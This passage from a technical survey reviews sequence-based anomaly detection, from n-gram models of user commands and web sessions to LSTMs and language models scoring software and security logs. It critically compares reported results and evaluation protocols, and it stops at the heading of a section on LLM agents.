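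Two of the researchers, DuMouchel and Schonlau, had already designed a test based on pairs of commands. *A Fast Computer Intrusion Detection Algorithm Based on Hypothesis Testing* (1998) compares a user's recent transitions from one command to the next with a table of that user's past transition probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the recent transitions follow the probabilities in the table. The alternative hypothesis is based on an analysis of historical differences, which lets the test concentrate on kinds of deviation that have occurred before.

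The 2001 collection gave researchers a common test, but *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, in which Maxion and Townsend extended the experiments, describes the success of masquerade detection as limited. They say the reasons are unclear, possibly because most papers do not explain where their detectors' errors come from.

Using colleagues as stand-ins for intruders has a more basic weakness, because colleagues doing ordinary work don't behave as intruders would. An intruder might search through system directories or read other people's files, which would be easier to detect than a colleague's programming, but one who has studied the account owner's habits might be harder to detect. The measured detection rate could therefore be too low or too high for real intruders. Lane says the test covers only a naive intruder who gains access to someone else's account.

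The results also depend on which user stands in for the intruder. Lane's detection rates for a single profile varied greatly from one stand-in to another. A detector can tell apart two users with different jobs by their tasks, without learning anything personal about either, but this would not help against a colleague with the same job. Tests of this kind also don't cover owners who misuse their own accounts, since the activity then comes from the account's legitimate user.

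### Intruder Detector: n-gram models of web sessions

Websites usually check a password once, at login. In *N-Gram-Based User Behavioral Model for Continuous User Authentication*, Milton, Robbins and Memon present Intruder Detector, a program meant to keep checking the user's identity during the session, in case someone else takes over a computer that is already logged in. It builds n-gram models from the log that a web server already keeps. They tested it on a US government site that offers training material for users of high-performance computers.

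A visit to one page can leave many log entries, because the browser also requests images and scripts. Milton and colleagues removed those extra requests and turned each remaining page request into a keyword, leaving out its parameters because they would have been too specific to model. A session then becomes a sequence of keywords such as profile, admin page, new bug form, admin page.

They smoothed the counts with the Kneser-Ney method, which divides the probability reserved for unseen sequences according to how many different contexts a keyword has followed, not just how often it occurred. A confirmation page that always follows the same form may be common, but it is unlikely to follow anything else.

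Intruder Detector attributes a session to a user or role by calculating the session's probability under every stored model and picking the model that gives the highest. To accept or reject a session, it scores the session under only the model for the claimed user or role and compares the score with a threshold. The researchers adjusted this score for length so that the same threshold would work for short and long sequences.

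They first attributed sessions to four roles: ordinary users, administrators, managers and technologists. They then tried to identify 31 individuals who each had at least two sessions and 80 keywords. Milton (2015), in *User Behavioral Modeling of Web-Based Systems for Continuous User Authentication*, repeated both tests with three years of logs instead of nine months. The results were:

| Test | Candidates | Best n | Sessions attributed correctly |
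|---|---|---|---|
| First, by role | 4 roles | 2 | 110 to 124 of 154 (71% to 81%) |
| First, by person | 31 people | 2 | 11 to 13 of 28 (39% to 46%) |
| Second, by role | 4 roles, 3,945 users | 2 | about 65%, averaged over roles |
| Second, by person | 10 people | little difference from 2 to 5 | about 60%, averaged over people |

The ranges in the first test come from ten random choices of training data. Milton and colleagues report average accuracies of 80.5% and 46%, but these equal the best results in each range (124/154 and 13/28), so the true averages were probably lower. With 31 people, random guessing would identify about 3% of sessions correctly, so the models did learn something about individuals. But the researchers say they have very little confidence in the result because there were only 28 test sessions.

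Longer n-grams generally did not help. In the first test, accuracy fell in most cases as n increased, probably because the sessions contained too few examples of longer sequences. Exceptions included one of the site's most active users, a technologist whose share of correctly attributed sessions rose from about 60% with n = 2 to 80% with n = 5.

Milton also reports an accuracy of 93% to 94% for the ten individuals, which seems to conflict with the 60% in the table. The difference comes from how she calculates accuracy. For each person, she counts the correct yes-or-no answers to whether a session belongs to that person, then averages over the ten people. A wrong attribution makes two of a session's ten answers wrong, one for the real owner and one for the person chosen, and leaves the other eight correct. Random guessing would attribute 10% of sessions correctly and still have an accuracy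 of

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%

Milton has little confidence in the accuracy figures because some users and roles supplied much more data than others. She therefore reports further measures, including a false positive rate below 5% for individuals with n = 5. This rate is the share of other people's sessions that the program attributes to a given person, which in authentication would mean accepting an impostor. If the program raised an alarm whenever it attributed a session to someone other than the account's owner, and it attributed 60% of the owner's sessions correctly, it would raise false alarms on the other 40%.

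Some of the success with individuals may also come from their roles. Milton's ten people included five administrators but only one ordinary user, and the program did best on that ordinary user. Roles partly reflect permissions, since administrators can open pages that ordinary users cannot. A model can learn this difference from the log, but the website's permission settings already record it.

### Accepting or rejecting a short sequence

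Checking whether a session fitted a given role worked better than attributing the session to a role. Milton and colleagues tested each role's model on sequences of two to nine keywords. The models rarely rejected sequences from their own role if these had more than four keywords. Sequences from other roles were harder to classify, because users in different roles may make the same few page requests. The model for ordinary users correctly classified over 90% of all sequences once the sequences had more than three keywords. The managers' model reached 92%, but only with nine keywords.

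The administrators' model correctly rejected an average of only 71% of sequences from other roles, even at the longest length. This matters because misuse of administrators' accounts can do the most damage. The paper also gives 68% for managers, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%. Milton later named administrators and technologists as the difficult roles, so the 68% may belong to the technologists.

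These tests show whether a session fits a role, not whether it comes from the right person, so an administrator using another administrator's account could easily pass.

When Intruder Detector raises an alarm, it asks for the password again or for a supervisor's approval. If the user passes, the program adds the unfamiliar sequence to the profile. This lets the profile follow changes in the user's work or in the website, and legitimate users lose only a few seconds to a false alarm. The check also works against someone who sits down at an unattended computer. But an intruder who has stolen the password can enter it again, and the program then adds the intruder's behaviour to the owner's profile.

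### How regular developers' sessions are

Caldeira and colleagues had all 37 students work on the same six programming problems in the same room, whereas tasks varied in the Purdue data and the web logs. They compared n-gram models of the students' actions with models of Jane Austen's novels. The cross-entropy of the novels was higher at every n, and both curves flattened at about n = 3 or 4. A developer's last two or three actions therefore contain most of the information an n-gram model can use to predict the next one. The gap between the curves is less informative, because a novel has many more distinct words than a code editor has actions.

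Caldeira and colleagues measured regularity but did not test intrusion detection. They calculated the cross-entropy on the students' sessions as a group, training on four fifths of the data and scoring the rest. A low cross-entropy could mean that the students all behaved alike. That would make a masquerader harder to detect, because a personal profile is useful only if it predicts its owner better than it predicts other people.

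The researchers also grouped the students by their mix of activities, such as editing, running and debugging code, and called each mix a fingerprint. The 37 students had only 19 different fingerprints, and five of the eight lowest-scoring students shared one. The recordings cover a single contest, so they cannot show whether a student would have the same fingerprint on another day.

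## Case 4: fault detection in software logs

Servers and devices log messages to help engineers work out what went wrong. The anomalies in these logs are mostly faults, such as a failed write or a crash, and nobody is trying to disguise them. Lane had 1,000 symbols for each person's profile, whereas a storage system can log millions of events from the same few programs, which is enough to train neural networks. Much of the research on these logs now uses neural networks, but it is still unclear how much they improve on methods based on counting.

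### An n-gram model against a neural network

*Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing* (Mäntylä, Varela and Hashemi, 2022) compared the two approaches for Profilence, a company that runs Android devices for days to expose faults that develop slowly. The first data set came from one automated test of a camera app. The 100 normal runs selected from it contained 4.5 million events, which Drain reduced to 3,783 templates. The second was a public log from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores large files in blocks across many machines. The log has one trace per block, and its 558,223 normal traces contain only 17 templates and average about 20 events each.

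The team trained an n-gram model and an LSTM on half of the normal traces. Neither data set has labels for individual faulty events, so they tested how often each model's top prediction for the next event was correct on the other half. They reasoned that if a model predicts normal events well, its mistakes in a failed run probably point to the fault. This test is indirect because better predictions of normal events do not guarantee better detection of faults.

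| n | Android, n-gram | Android, LSTM | HDFS, n-gram | HDFS, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.846 |
| 7 | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.900 |

Always guessing the most common event would have been right 47.6% of the time on the Android logs and 15.4% on HDFS. On HDFS, the n-gram model was slightly more accurate than the LSTM at every context length. On the Android logs, the LSTM's best accuracy was 1.7 percentage points above the n-gram model's, because the LSTM kept improving with longer contexts while the n-gram model got worse after n = 5.

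The decline probably comes from long runs that never occurred in training, since the n-gram model had no smoothing and could not fall back on a shorter context. Mäntylä and colleagues suspected that smoothing matters less for software logs than for language, but did not test this.

The difference in running time was much larger. On an office computer, the n-gram model took 5.7 seconds to learn the Android logs and the LSTM took 1 hour 55 minutes. A machine with two graphics processors cut the LSTM's time to 11 minutes. The company preferred the n-gram model because its full range of tests would need over 1,000 times as much computation, which would take the office computer about an hour and a half with n-gram models and 80 days with LSTMs.

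### Locating the start of a fault

Even at 85% accuracy, the n-gram model mispredicts about 6,900 events in an average normal Android run of 45,474, so an alarm at every wrong prediction would be useless. Mäntylä and colleagues therefore gave each event two continuous scores: the number of times it followed the same preceding events in the baseline, and its probability given those events. The negative logarithm of that probability is the event's surprisal.

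These are some of the scores from a faulty HDFS trace:

| Position in trace | Occurrences | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1,074 | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| 22 | 30 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| 23 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 93 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 28 | 1,141 | 0.98 | 0.0 |

The probability drops at position 22 and recovers immediately, because the next events are the ones that usually follow that rare step. It therefore shows where the trace departed from the common sequence. The count stays low until the rare step has left the window, so it shows how long the step's effect lasts. Like t-stide, the count penalises any rare routine, even a harmless one.

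In a failed Android run of about 65,000 events, the individual scores were too noisy to read, so the team plotted moving averages over 100 and 1,000 events. The averages showed long anomalous regions. An engineer would start reading the log near the beginning of one, since the cause may come well before the visible failure. Profilence found the plots promising and planned to add them to its service. But the team did not measure how often the plots led to the real cause, and only two of the 275 recorded runs of the camera test ended in an exception.

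### DeepLog and the list of likely events

The LSTM in this comparison closely resembles the one in *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017), an influential earlier system. *DeepLog* trained a network on normal traces to assign a probability to every possible next event, given the last few. The detector accepts an event if it is among the k most likely, and flags the whole trace if any event is not. On HDFS, *DeepLog* used the previous ten events and set k to 9, out of 29 templates.

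They trained it on only 4,855 normal HDFS traces and compared it with an n-gram model:

| Model | False alarms, of 553,366 normal traces | Faulty traces missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 833 | 619 | 0.96 |
| n-gram, one preceding event | 1,360 | 739 | 0.94 |

The n-gram model did best with one preceding event and became much worse with more, whereas Mäntylä's did best on HDFS with nine. Baseline size may explain the difference, as Mäntylä's team trained on about 279,000 HDFS traces and could count far more of the long event sequences.

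DeepLog learns by minimising cross-entropy, but its alarm rule uses only the order of the predicted probabilities. It accepts the nine most likely events and raises an alarm for any other. Suppose that in one context the network gives one event a probability of 0.99 and the second most likely event 0.001. DeepLog accepts the second event because of its rank, although its surprisal is 10 bits. In another context, 20 events might each have a probability of 0.05. Eleven of them would raise alarms, although their surprisal is only 4.3 bits. A surprisal threshold of 8 bits would reverse both decisions.

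The ranking rule still works if the network's probabilities are too high or too low, provided their order is right. An engineer can also base k on the program. Du and colleagues suggest setting it to the largest number of branches at any point in the workflow. But the rule uses the same k where only one event can follow and where many can. It also gives only a yes or no, so it cannot show which of two flagged traces is stranger.

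Lowering k catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. With k = 5, DeepLog missed only one faulty trace, but 0.2% of normal events fell outside the list. That is about 20,000 events, and if each were in a different trace, nearly 4% of normal traces would raise an alarm.

Some faults leave the order of events unchanged. To detect these, DeepLog also trains a neural network for each template to predict the numbers in the message and the time since the previous event. When Du's team slowed network traffic at two points while a cloud system was creating virtual machines, these models flagged exactly those two points.

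DeepLog did badly on the log of the Blue Gene/L (BGL) supercomputer, in which many message types appear only in certain periods. After training on the first 1% of the log, it flagged 40.1% of normal messages, and training on the first 10% reduced this only to 38.2%. The rates fell to 1.7% and 1.1% when it updated itself after every false alarm. These updates require someone to check each alarm, and a rate of 1.7% over roughly 4.4 million normal messages still means about 74,000 false alarms.

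### What simple checks catch

The HDFS results say little about order if the faults are visible without it. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023), examined six public data sets and concluded that most of their anomalies have no direct connection with the sequence of events. They also published their programs in a repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, with results for HDFS. The baseline was about 1% of the normal traces, and the test included 552,640 normal traces and 16,838 faulty ones:

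| Check | Faulty traces caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of event | 36.0% | 95 | 0.53 |
| Trace length | 37.0% | 56 | 0.54 |
| Either of these | 53.7% | 148 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of events | 80.4% | 1,311 | 0.85 |
| Runs of three events | 93.3% | 3,273 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of events and trace length | 90.2% | 1,358 | 0.91 |
| Number of events of each type | 99.0% | 1,373 | 0.96 |

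The last check ignores the order of events. It counts how often each type of event occurs in a trace and raises an alarm if no baseline trace has similar counts. Its F1 matches DeepLog's to two decimal places. On another version of the HDFS data, the group's *count vector clustering* program reached 0.989, compared with 0.951 for n-grams.

The traces show why counting works. The most common normal trace has 22 events, while two of the three most common faulty traces have only two, because work on the block stopped almost immediately. Those two events also occur next to each other near the start of normal traces, so a table of pairs would not flag them. The anomaly is that the trace ends there, which a model could learn from an end marker like the one Mäntylä's team added to every trace. The three most common normal traces contain the same events and differ only in the position of one event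 among the first four, so much of the variation in order in HDFS is harmless.

On BGL, an even simpler check for message types absent from a baseline of 43,992 normal messages flagged 99.95% of the faulty messages and 0.11% of the normal ones. Landauer's group drew this baseline at random from the whole log, so it included message types from every period, whereas Du's team trained on the beginning of the log, as someone installing a detector would have to.

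A high score on HDFS or BGL is therefore poor evidence that a model has learnt anything about the order of events. This weakens the case for neural networks and also for n-grams, since an n-gram model that matches an LSTM on such easy data might not match it on harder logs.

### Stricter tests in 2026

Researchers still use these data sets to test new detectors. *ContraLog* (2026), for example, tests a neural method on HDFS, BGL and the log of another supercomputer, Thunderbird.

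Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured how much the usual way of dividing data into training and test sets inflates a detector's score. After a random split of HDFS, 99.95% of the test traces had the same event counts as some training trace. The researchers then tested detectors on harder splits. On HDFS, they kept all traces with identical counts on the same side. On BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. They report average precision, which is high when faulty traces rank above normal ones and roughly equals the share of faulty traces when the ranking is random.

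| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, separate counts | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| LSTM on event order | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Decision trees on the words in templates | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

The ranking of the detectors depends on the test. On HDFS, simple counts did best when the test traces were unfamiliar, but the results varied so much between splits that the ranking is uncertain. On BGL, 1,222 of the 2,746 templates first appeared in the test period. The LSTM received them all as the same "unknown" symbol, while a detector that reads words could use any familiar words in them.

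All the detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested learnt from labelled faults, so their results may not apply to models trained only on normal traces. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) tested four detectors that need no labels, in 672 combinations of data set, detector and preparation. Training on randomly chosen data instead of the earliest data inflated the results of supervised detectors but not of these four. The difference between the two BGL experiments may therefore be due more to the detectors than to the sampling.

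Nyyssölä and colleagues used seven data sets, including a new one called LO2Token, and the results varied too much to recommend one method for all of them. Even converting messages to templates helped on some data sets and hurt on others.

Neither 2026 comparison included an n-gram model of event order, so the direct evidence still comes from Mäntylä's and Du's teams. On the Android and HDFS logs, the best n-gram and LSTM results differed by about two percentage points or less. Du and colleagues found larger gaps on two logs from OpenStack, a cloud system, with F1 scores of 0.98 for DeepLog and 0.95 for n-grams on one log, and 0.97 and 0.91 on the other. Counting is still a sensible first choice because it takes so little computation, but none of these studies compared it with a neural model on faults that only the order of events would reveal.

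### Grammars and code length

Some faults of that kind involve many steps that are each normal. Wang, Han and Fang (2011), in *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression*, looked for these faults by measuring how much a trace adds to a compressed description of normal behaviour. They illustrate the idea with gzip, a common compression program, which compresses the normal sequences 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1235 to 30 bytes. Appending another 1234 adds no bytes, 1237 adds one, and 32145 adds five.

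Compressed length and surprisal are the same kind of measure because a good code gives short codewords to likely events. If four events have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the best binary codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits equal the events' surprisals. In general, an event with probability P needs about -log₂ P bits.

The conversion also works in reverse. If no code is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(-length) over all the codes is at most 1, so each term can serve as a probability. A compressor therefore implies a probability model even if it never calculates a probability. With C for compressed length in bits:

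C(baseline + trace) - C(baseline) ≈ -log₂ P(trace | baseline)

Dividing the compressed size by the number of events gives the cross-entropy. When Landauer's group compressed the HDFS traces, their size fell from 6 bits per event to 0.63.

Gzip is poorly suited to logs because it discards older data and works on bytes rather than events. Wang and colleagues instead used a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a repeated sequence, much as in byte-pair merging. For example, if the normal traces are 1234, 1235 and 1237, and A stands for 123, the traces become A4, A5 and A7. The grammar needs three symbols to define A, six for the three traces and three to list them, or 12 in total.

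- A new trace, 1239, becomes A9 and adds two symbols.
- The trace 2238 shares only 23 with the grammar. With B standing for 23, it becomes 2B8, which takes three symbols. Defining B takes two more, and rewriting A as 1B saves one, so the trace adds four.

Dividing by the trace's length of four gives densities of 0.5 and 1.

The researchers tested this on two real bugs, using traces of the source-code lines that a program executed. In the web server lighttpd, two of 1,000 requests timed out. The two faulty traces each added 41 symbols to the grammar, and the next highest of 4,996 traces added three. In memcached, which keeps data in memory for quick access, the three faulty traces added 27 symbols each, and no other trace added more than one. Every step from one line to the next in the memcached bug was valid, so Wang's team argue that a model of single transitions would miss it and that an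 n-gram model would catch it only with a long enough window, but they did not run either model for comparison.

They also scored some of the New Mexico system-call traces. For xlock, a normal trace added the most symbols, 776, compared with 183 and 176 for the two attacks. Density corrects for length, as average surprisal does, and it was highest for the two attacks, at 0.37 and 0.38. No normal trace exceeded 0.11.

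The grammar captures long patterns, but learning and scoring are slow. Learning 9.2 million system calls from a name server took over four hours, and scoring then ran at 89 calls per second. The method also seems likely to miss loops, as average surprisal does. A program that keeps repeating a normal run adds only about two symbols each time the loop doubles in length, so its density falls the longer it is stuck.

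## Case 5: language models reading security logs

Most of the detectors so far turned each event into one symbol from a fixed list. This suits system calls better than log-on records, where the evidence is often in the user and computer names. A log-on by user U66 to computer C1966 is ordinary if U66 works on that computer and suspicious if not. As with file paths, including the names in the symbols makes the list too long, and dropping them loses the evidence.

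A neural language model avoids this choice by splitting the text of each log line into words or characters and predicting each one from those before it. The score is still average surprisal, but the network calculates the probabilities from weights shared across all contexts instead of taking them from a table of counts. It can therefore use the whole line so far and still give a usable estimate for a combination that never occurred in the baseline.

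Splitting log lines into words keeps the sequences short, but every rare or new word becomes the same "unknown" symbol. Characters can spell any name, including that of a newly installed computer, but they make the sequences much longer. Either way, each sequence is a single record, so the model mainly learns which computers go with which users. It needs an extra mechanism to learn which records follow each other.

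### Log-ons at Los Alamos

In *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection*, Tuor, Baerwolf and colleagues (2017) tested this on 58 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory's internal network. During the first 30 days, a red team (people who attack a network with its owner's permission) broke into accounts. The researchers used only the log-on records, with codes in place of real names.

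The detector starts with random weights. Each day, it scores every line with the model from the day before, ranks the lines for an analyst, and then trains on that day's lines. It uses no labels, so the red team's lines enter the baseline with the rest.

The basic network was an LSTM that predicts each symbol from the earlier ones in the line. A bidirectional version also uses the later ones. Its scores measure how badly each symbol fits its surroundings, but they do not add up to the log-probability of the line, because the network uses neighbouring symbols to predict each other. For comparison, the team gave two standard anomaly detectors 108 daily statistics about each user. The better of these was an isolation forest, which flags cases that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest.

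| Method | What it scores | AUROC | Share flagged to catch 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on daily statistics | one user's day | 0.763 | 55% |
| Bidirectional network, words | one user's day | 0.876 | 14% |
| Bidirectional network, characters | one line | 0.979 | 3% |

The last row can't be compared directly with the others, because 3% of lines and 14% of user-days are different amounts of work. When the researchers scored each user's day by its most surprising line, the character network's AUROC fell to 0.846. The fairer comparison is therefore between the first two rows, where the language model still clearly leads.

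### What an analyst receives

*Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection* (Brown and Hutchinson, 2018) reports over seven million user log-on lines on this network on each of two days, so flagging 3% of them would give an analyst at least 210,000 lines a day. The second of those days had 261 red-team lines, more than any other day. At 80% detection, about one flagged line in 1,000 that day would belong to an attack, and on most days the share would be far lower. For half of that day's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.003%.

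An analyst could shorten the list by grouping lines by computer. According to *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020), all the red team's attacks came from four computers. The better of two statistical models in that study ranked one of them first among all source computers and another 74th, but the other two 2,754th and 6,984th. Having only four sources also weakens the benchmark, because hundreds of attack lines from the same computer are not independent tests.

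Data preparation also affects test results. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, surveyed how researchers use the Los Alamos logs to test detectors of intruders who move between computers. Larroche objects to filters that rely on knowing where the attacks are, which a defender would not know. When Larroche prepared the data more realistically, the results for three well-known detectors differed significantly from the published ones.

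The language models of Tuor's team were not among those three, but a similar objection applies to them. The team left weekends and holidays out of the test because activity is very different then and no attacks took place on those days. In practice the team would use a separate model for those days, but the test doesn't count any false alarms that model would raise.

### Explaining an alarm

Because a word model gives every field its own surprisal, an analyst can see which part of a line caused the alarm. Brown and Hutchinson's paper includes this red-team log-on:

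| Field | Model's top prediction | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Source computer | C1823 | C17693 |
| Destination computer | Kerberos | C1966 |
| Authentication type | ? | NTLM |
| Log-on type | Network | Network |
| Outcome | Success | Success |

In a normal line that the researchers show, the network also got the source computer wrong but predicted the destination correctly. An analyst can check the unexpected destination and authentication type.

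Brown and Hutchinson also added attention, which gives each earlier position in the line a weight in the next prediction. They hoped the weights would show what a prediction depended on. When predicting the destination computer, the network put almost half the weight on the user's domain, DOM1, which is very common in these logs. It predicted Kerberos, which is an authentication method, not a computer. The researchers concluded that each field might need its own vocabulary. The weights helped to diagnose this fault in the model, but the surprisals were more useful for investigating the log-on.

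Even a correct breakdown can mislead if the score includes text that has little to do with behaviour. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model with eight billion weights on simulated workplace logs. Each text covered one user's day, starting with a profile that included the user's place in the organisation and personality scores, followed by the day's activity. Average surprisal had an AUROC of 0.663 over the whole text, 0.843 over the activity alone, and 0.464 over the profile alone, which is slightly worse than chance.

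The profile still affected the activity score, because the model used it to predict what came next. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another user's profile, the same activity became more surprising. An alarm may therefore partly reflect the user's profile.

Angdembay also examined five internal features (patterns of neuron activity) that were more active on days of misuse. Removing them made logged behaviour harder to predict, but no more so on days of misuse than on matched normal days. The model used these features to predict behaviour generally, so their activity on a flagged day is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

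### System calls with timing and other details

Language models can also use details that system-call tables omit. Fournier and colleagues gave their networks each call's name, return value, process, thread and timing. They scored whole web requests by perplexity instead of raw likelihood, because normal requests in their training data ranged from 238 to 4,645 calls.

They compared the 4-gram model with an LSTM and two newer networks. A Transformer can relate any two positions in a sequence directly, but its cost grows with the square of the length. A Longformer reduces the cost by looking mainly at a window of recent positions. The AUROC for each disturbance was:

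| Disturbance | 4-gram | LSTM | Transformer | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer simultaneous connections | 0.515 | 0.799 | 0.978 | 0.936 |
| Overloaded processor | 0.009 | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.679 |
| Heavy disk logging | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Script cache switched off | 0.652 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Connection reuse switched off | 0.226 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Encryption switched off | 0.505 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.984 |

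No network was best at everything. The LSTM was weakest on the connection limit, and the Longformer missed many overloads, apparently because the useful earlier calls lay outside its window. Every model detected disk logging easily because it changed which calls were common, so simple counts would probably have caught it too.

The 4-gram model was even less useful than some of its F1 scores suggest. It scored 0.667 on three disturbances, but half of the requests in those tests were disturbed, so flagging every request would have scored the same. Its F1 of 0.532 on the overloads is also what flagging every request would have scored.

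The training set contained 999,063 normal requests, or about 1.1 billion system calls. Recording them took less than 17 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. The data covers a single application in a single configuration. The researchers tried over 80 network configurations, and each took about a day on a server with four graphics processors.

Larger networks predicted normal requests better but detected disturbances worse. Enlarging the Transformer cut its cross-entropy on normal requests from 0.907 to 0.719, but the larger model also gave high probabilities to the disturbed requests. Mäntylä's comparison of n-grams and LSTMs measured only the prediction of normal events.

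### Past entries as context for perplexity

Some intruders stay in a network for weeks or months and spread their actions among normal activity. Security researchers call these attacks advanced persistent threats. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, built a detector for them called CAPTAIN, which scores each log entry by its perplexity, given the entries before it. It works in four steps:

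1. An encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers (vectors), processes the current entry and the previous ones.
2. A bridging network condenses the results into a small, fixed number of vectors. It processes the current entry first, so that it can pick out what is relevant from the past.
3. A language model with 0.6 billion weights receives these vectors, followed by the text of the current entry, and calculates the perplexity of that text.
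4. A filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it.

The condensed vectors that CAPTAIN uses also carry information about the entry it is scoring, so the score doesn't depend only on past entries. CAPTAIN is trained to reconstruct normal entries, and its perplexity partly measures how badly it reproduces an entry it has already processed in condensed form. An n-gram model never receives the symbol it has to predict.

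The test data, called ATLAS, consist of ten simulated attack campaigns recorded in browser, domain-name and Windows audit logs. After light preparation, the logs contain 3.2 million entries, 5.7% of which belong to attacks. For each campaign, the researchers trained on normal entries from the others. They compared CAPTAIN with AIRTAG, an earlier detector that converts each entry into 128 numbers and learns a boundary around the normal entries.

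Each attack line in the published AIRTAG files ended in a plus sign, which revealed its label and also affected a filter meant to remove false alarms. Without the signs, the filter kept fewer than 30% of the attack entries in the four single-computer campaigns at its recommended setting, so Otsu and colleagues left the filter out. AIRTAG's first training stage also uses attack entries, and these share a few distinctive names, such as payload.exe, across all ten campaigns. The team replaced those names in the training data so that AIRTAG could not memorise them.

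| Form of the logs | AIRTAG, average AUROC | CAPTAIN, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily prepared, first 32 tokens | 0.958 | 0.983 |
| Heavily prepared, first 64 tokens | 0.798 | 0.961 |
| Lightly prepared, up to 512 tokens | 0.684 | 0.929 |

AIRTAG did slightly better on four campaigns in the first row but lost accuracy when entries became longer. CAPTAIN was much more stable, so it needs less work from someone who knows the log format.

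The averages in the last row overstate how well both detectors performed, because the researchers replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. This is equivalent to reversing the detector's scores, which a defender would not know to do. On campaign S2, for example, CAPTAIN's reported 0.746 was originally 0.254. With the original values, the averages fall to 0.880 for CAPTAIN and 0.638 for AIRTAG.

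CAPTAIN failed on S2 because more than half of that campaign's entries were of harmless types that hardly occurred in the other campaigns. For example, S2 contained 146,629 entries about changes to the audit policy, compared with 72 to 77 in each of the other single-computer campaigns. Many of these entries also contained random-looking strings, so they were harder for the model to predict than the attacks were. Otsu and colleagues suggest adapting the threshold, updating the model or asking people for feedback, but did not test these remedies.

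### Attacks in the baseline

Otsu and colleagues trained CAPTAIN only on normal entries, about 200,000 in the first stage and 60,000 in the second. Attacks are easy to exclude from ATLAS because its entries are labelled, but an organisation's own logs have no such labels and may contain an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

The more common an attack is in the baseline, the harder it is to detect. If a step makes up a share c of what follows in a given context, a model that fits the baseline gives it a surprisal of -log₂ c, which is 16.6 bits at 0.001%, 5.6 bits at 2% and 4.3 bits at 5%. Fewer than 0.001% of the Los Alamos lines belonged to attacks, which helps explain why Tuor and colleagues could train on unlabelled logs. An attack could still make up a large share of what follows in a rare context, such as log-ons from a computer that only the intruder uses.

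*ContraLog* used HDFS storage logs to measure the effect of contamination on a neural network that also compares whole traces. Contamination of up to 2% reduced performance moderately. Performance fell more steeply from 3%, and F1 had dropped to 0.62 at 5%.

Other detectors may tolerate more contamination in their training data. *SIGL* (2020) describes a network that represents software installations as graphs. The network was fairly tolerant when malware made up 5% to 25% of its training data, even though the test included the same malware. Contamination was more likely to affect results for programs such as Firefox, whose normal installation was already hard to learn.

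*LogPurge* (2025) proposes filtering abnormal sequences out of the baseline before training. This helps only if the filter can identify anomalies before the detector exists, and it may also remove rare but legitimate behaviour.

### Order, longer context or text

Language models may improve on older methods because they use the order of events, a longer context, or the text that was lost when older methods replaced events with symbols. In the Los Alamos logs, the text of single lines seems to have been enough. When Tuor and colleagues added a second network that passed on a summary of each user's earlier lines, the best AUROC for single lines fell from 0.979 to 0.969. They suggest that daily training had already stored the users' habits in the weights. In Brown and Hutchinson's test, with one day of training, the same addition slightly raised the bidirectional character network's AUROC, from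 0.985 to 0.992.

CAPTAIN's results also suggest that a long history adds little. Its average AUROC was 0.866 with no past entries, 0.886 with one, 0.872 with five and 0.871 with nine. A plain language model without the bridge did worse than CAPTAIN, even after training on normal logs. Otsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the bridge's use of context, but CAPTAIN reached 0.866 without any past entries, so some of the bridge's benefit may come from the condensed copy of the current entry.

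Smoothing the scores helped more than past entries did, raising the average from 0.889 to 0.929. It works because attack entries in ATLAS come in long runs, so a suspicious entry usually has suspicious neighbours. Smoothing uses the position of entries in the log but depends little on their exact order within a run. The filter averages over later entries, so a live detector would have to wait for them before raising an alarm.

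Fournier and colleagues cannot separate the explanations, because their networks had both a longer context than the 4-gram model and more information about each call. The Transformer mostly used nearby calls, which suggests that the extra information mattered at least as much as the longer context.

Neither Tuor's team nor Otsu's compared its networks with an n-gram model of the same text. In ATLAS, every attack entry contains at least one of three names that normal entries lack. Even a check for words absent from the baseline would therefore catch every attack entry, although random strings would also cause many false alarms. None of these studies shuffled the past entries and scored the same logs again, which would test the effect of order more directly.

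## Case 6: the action sequences of LLM agents

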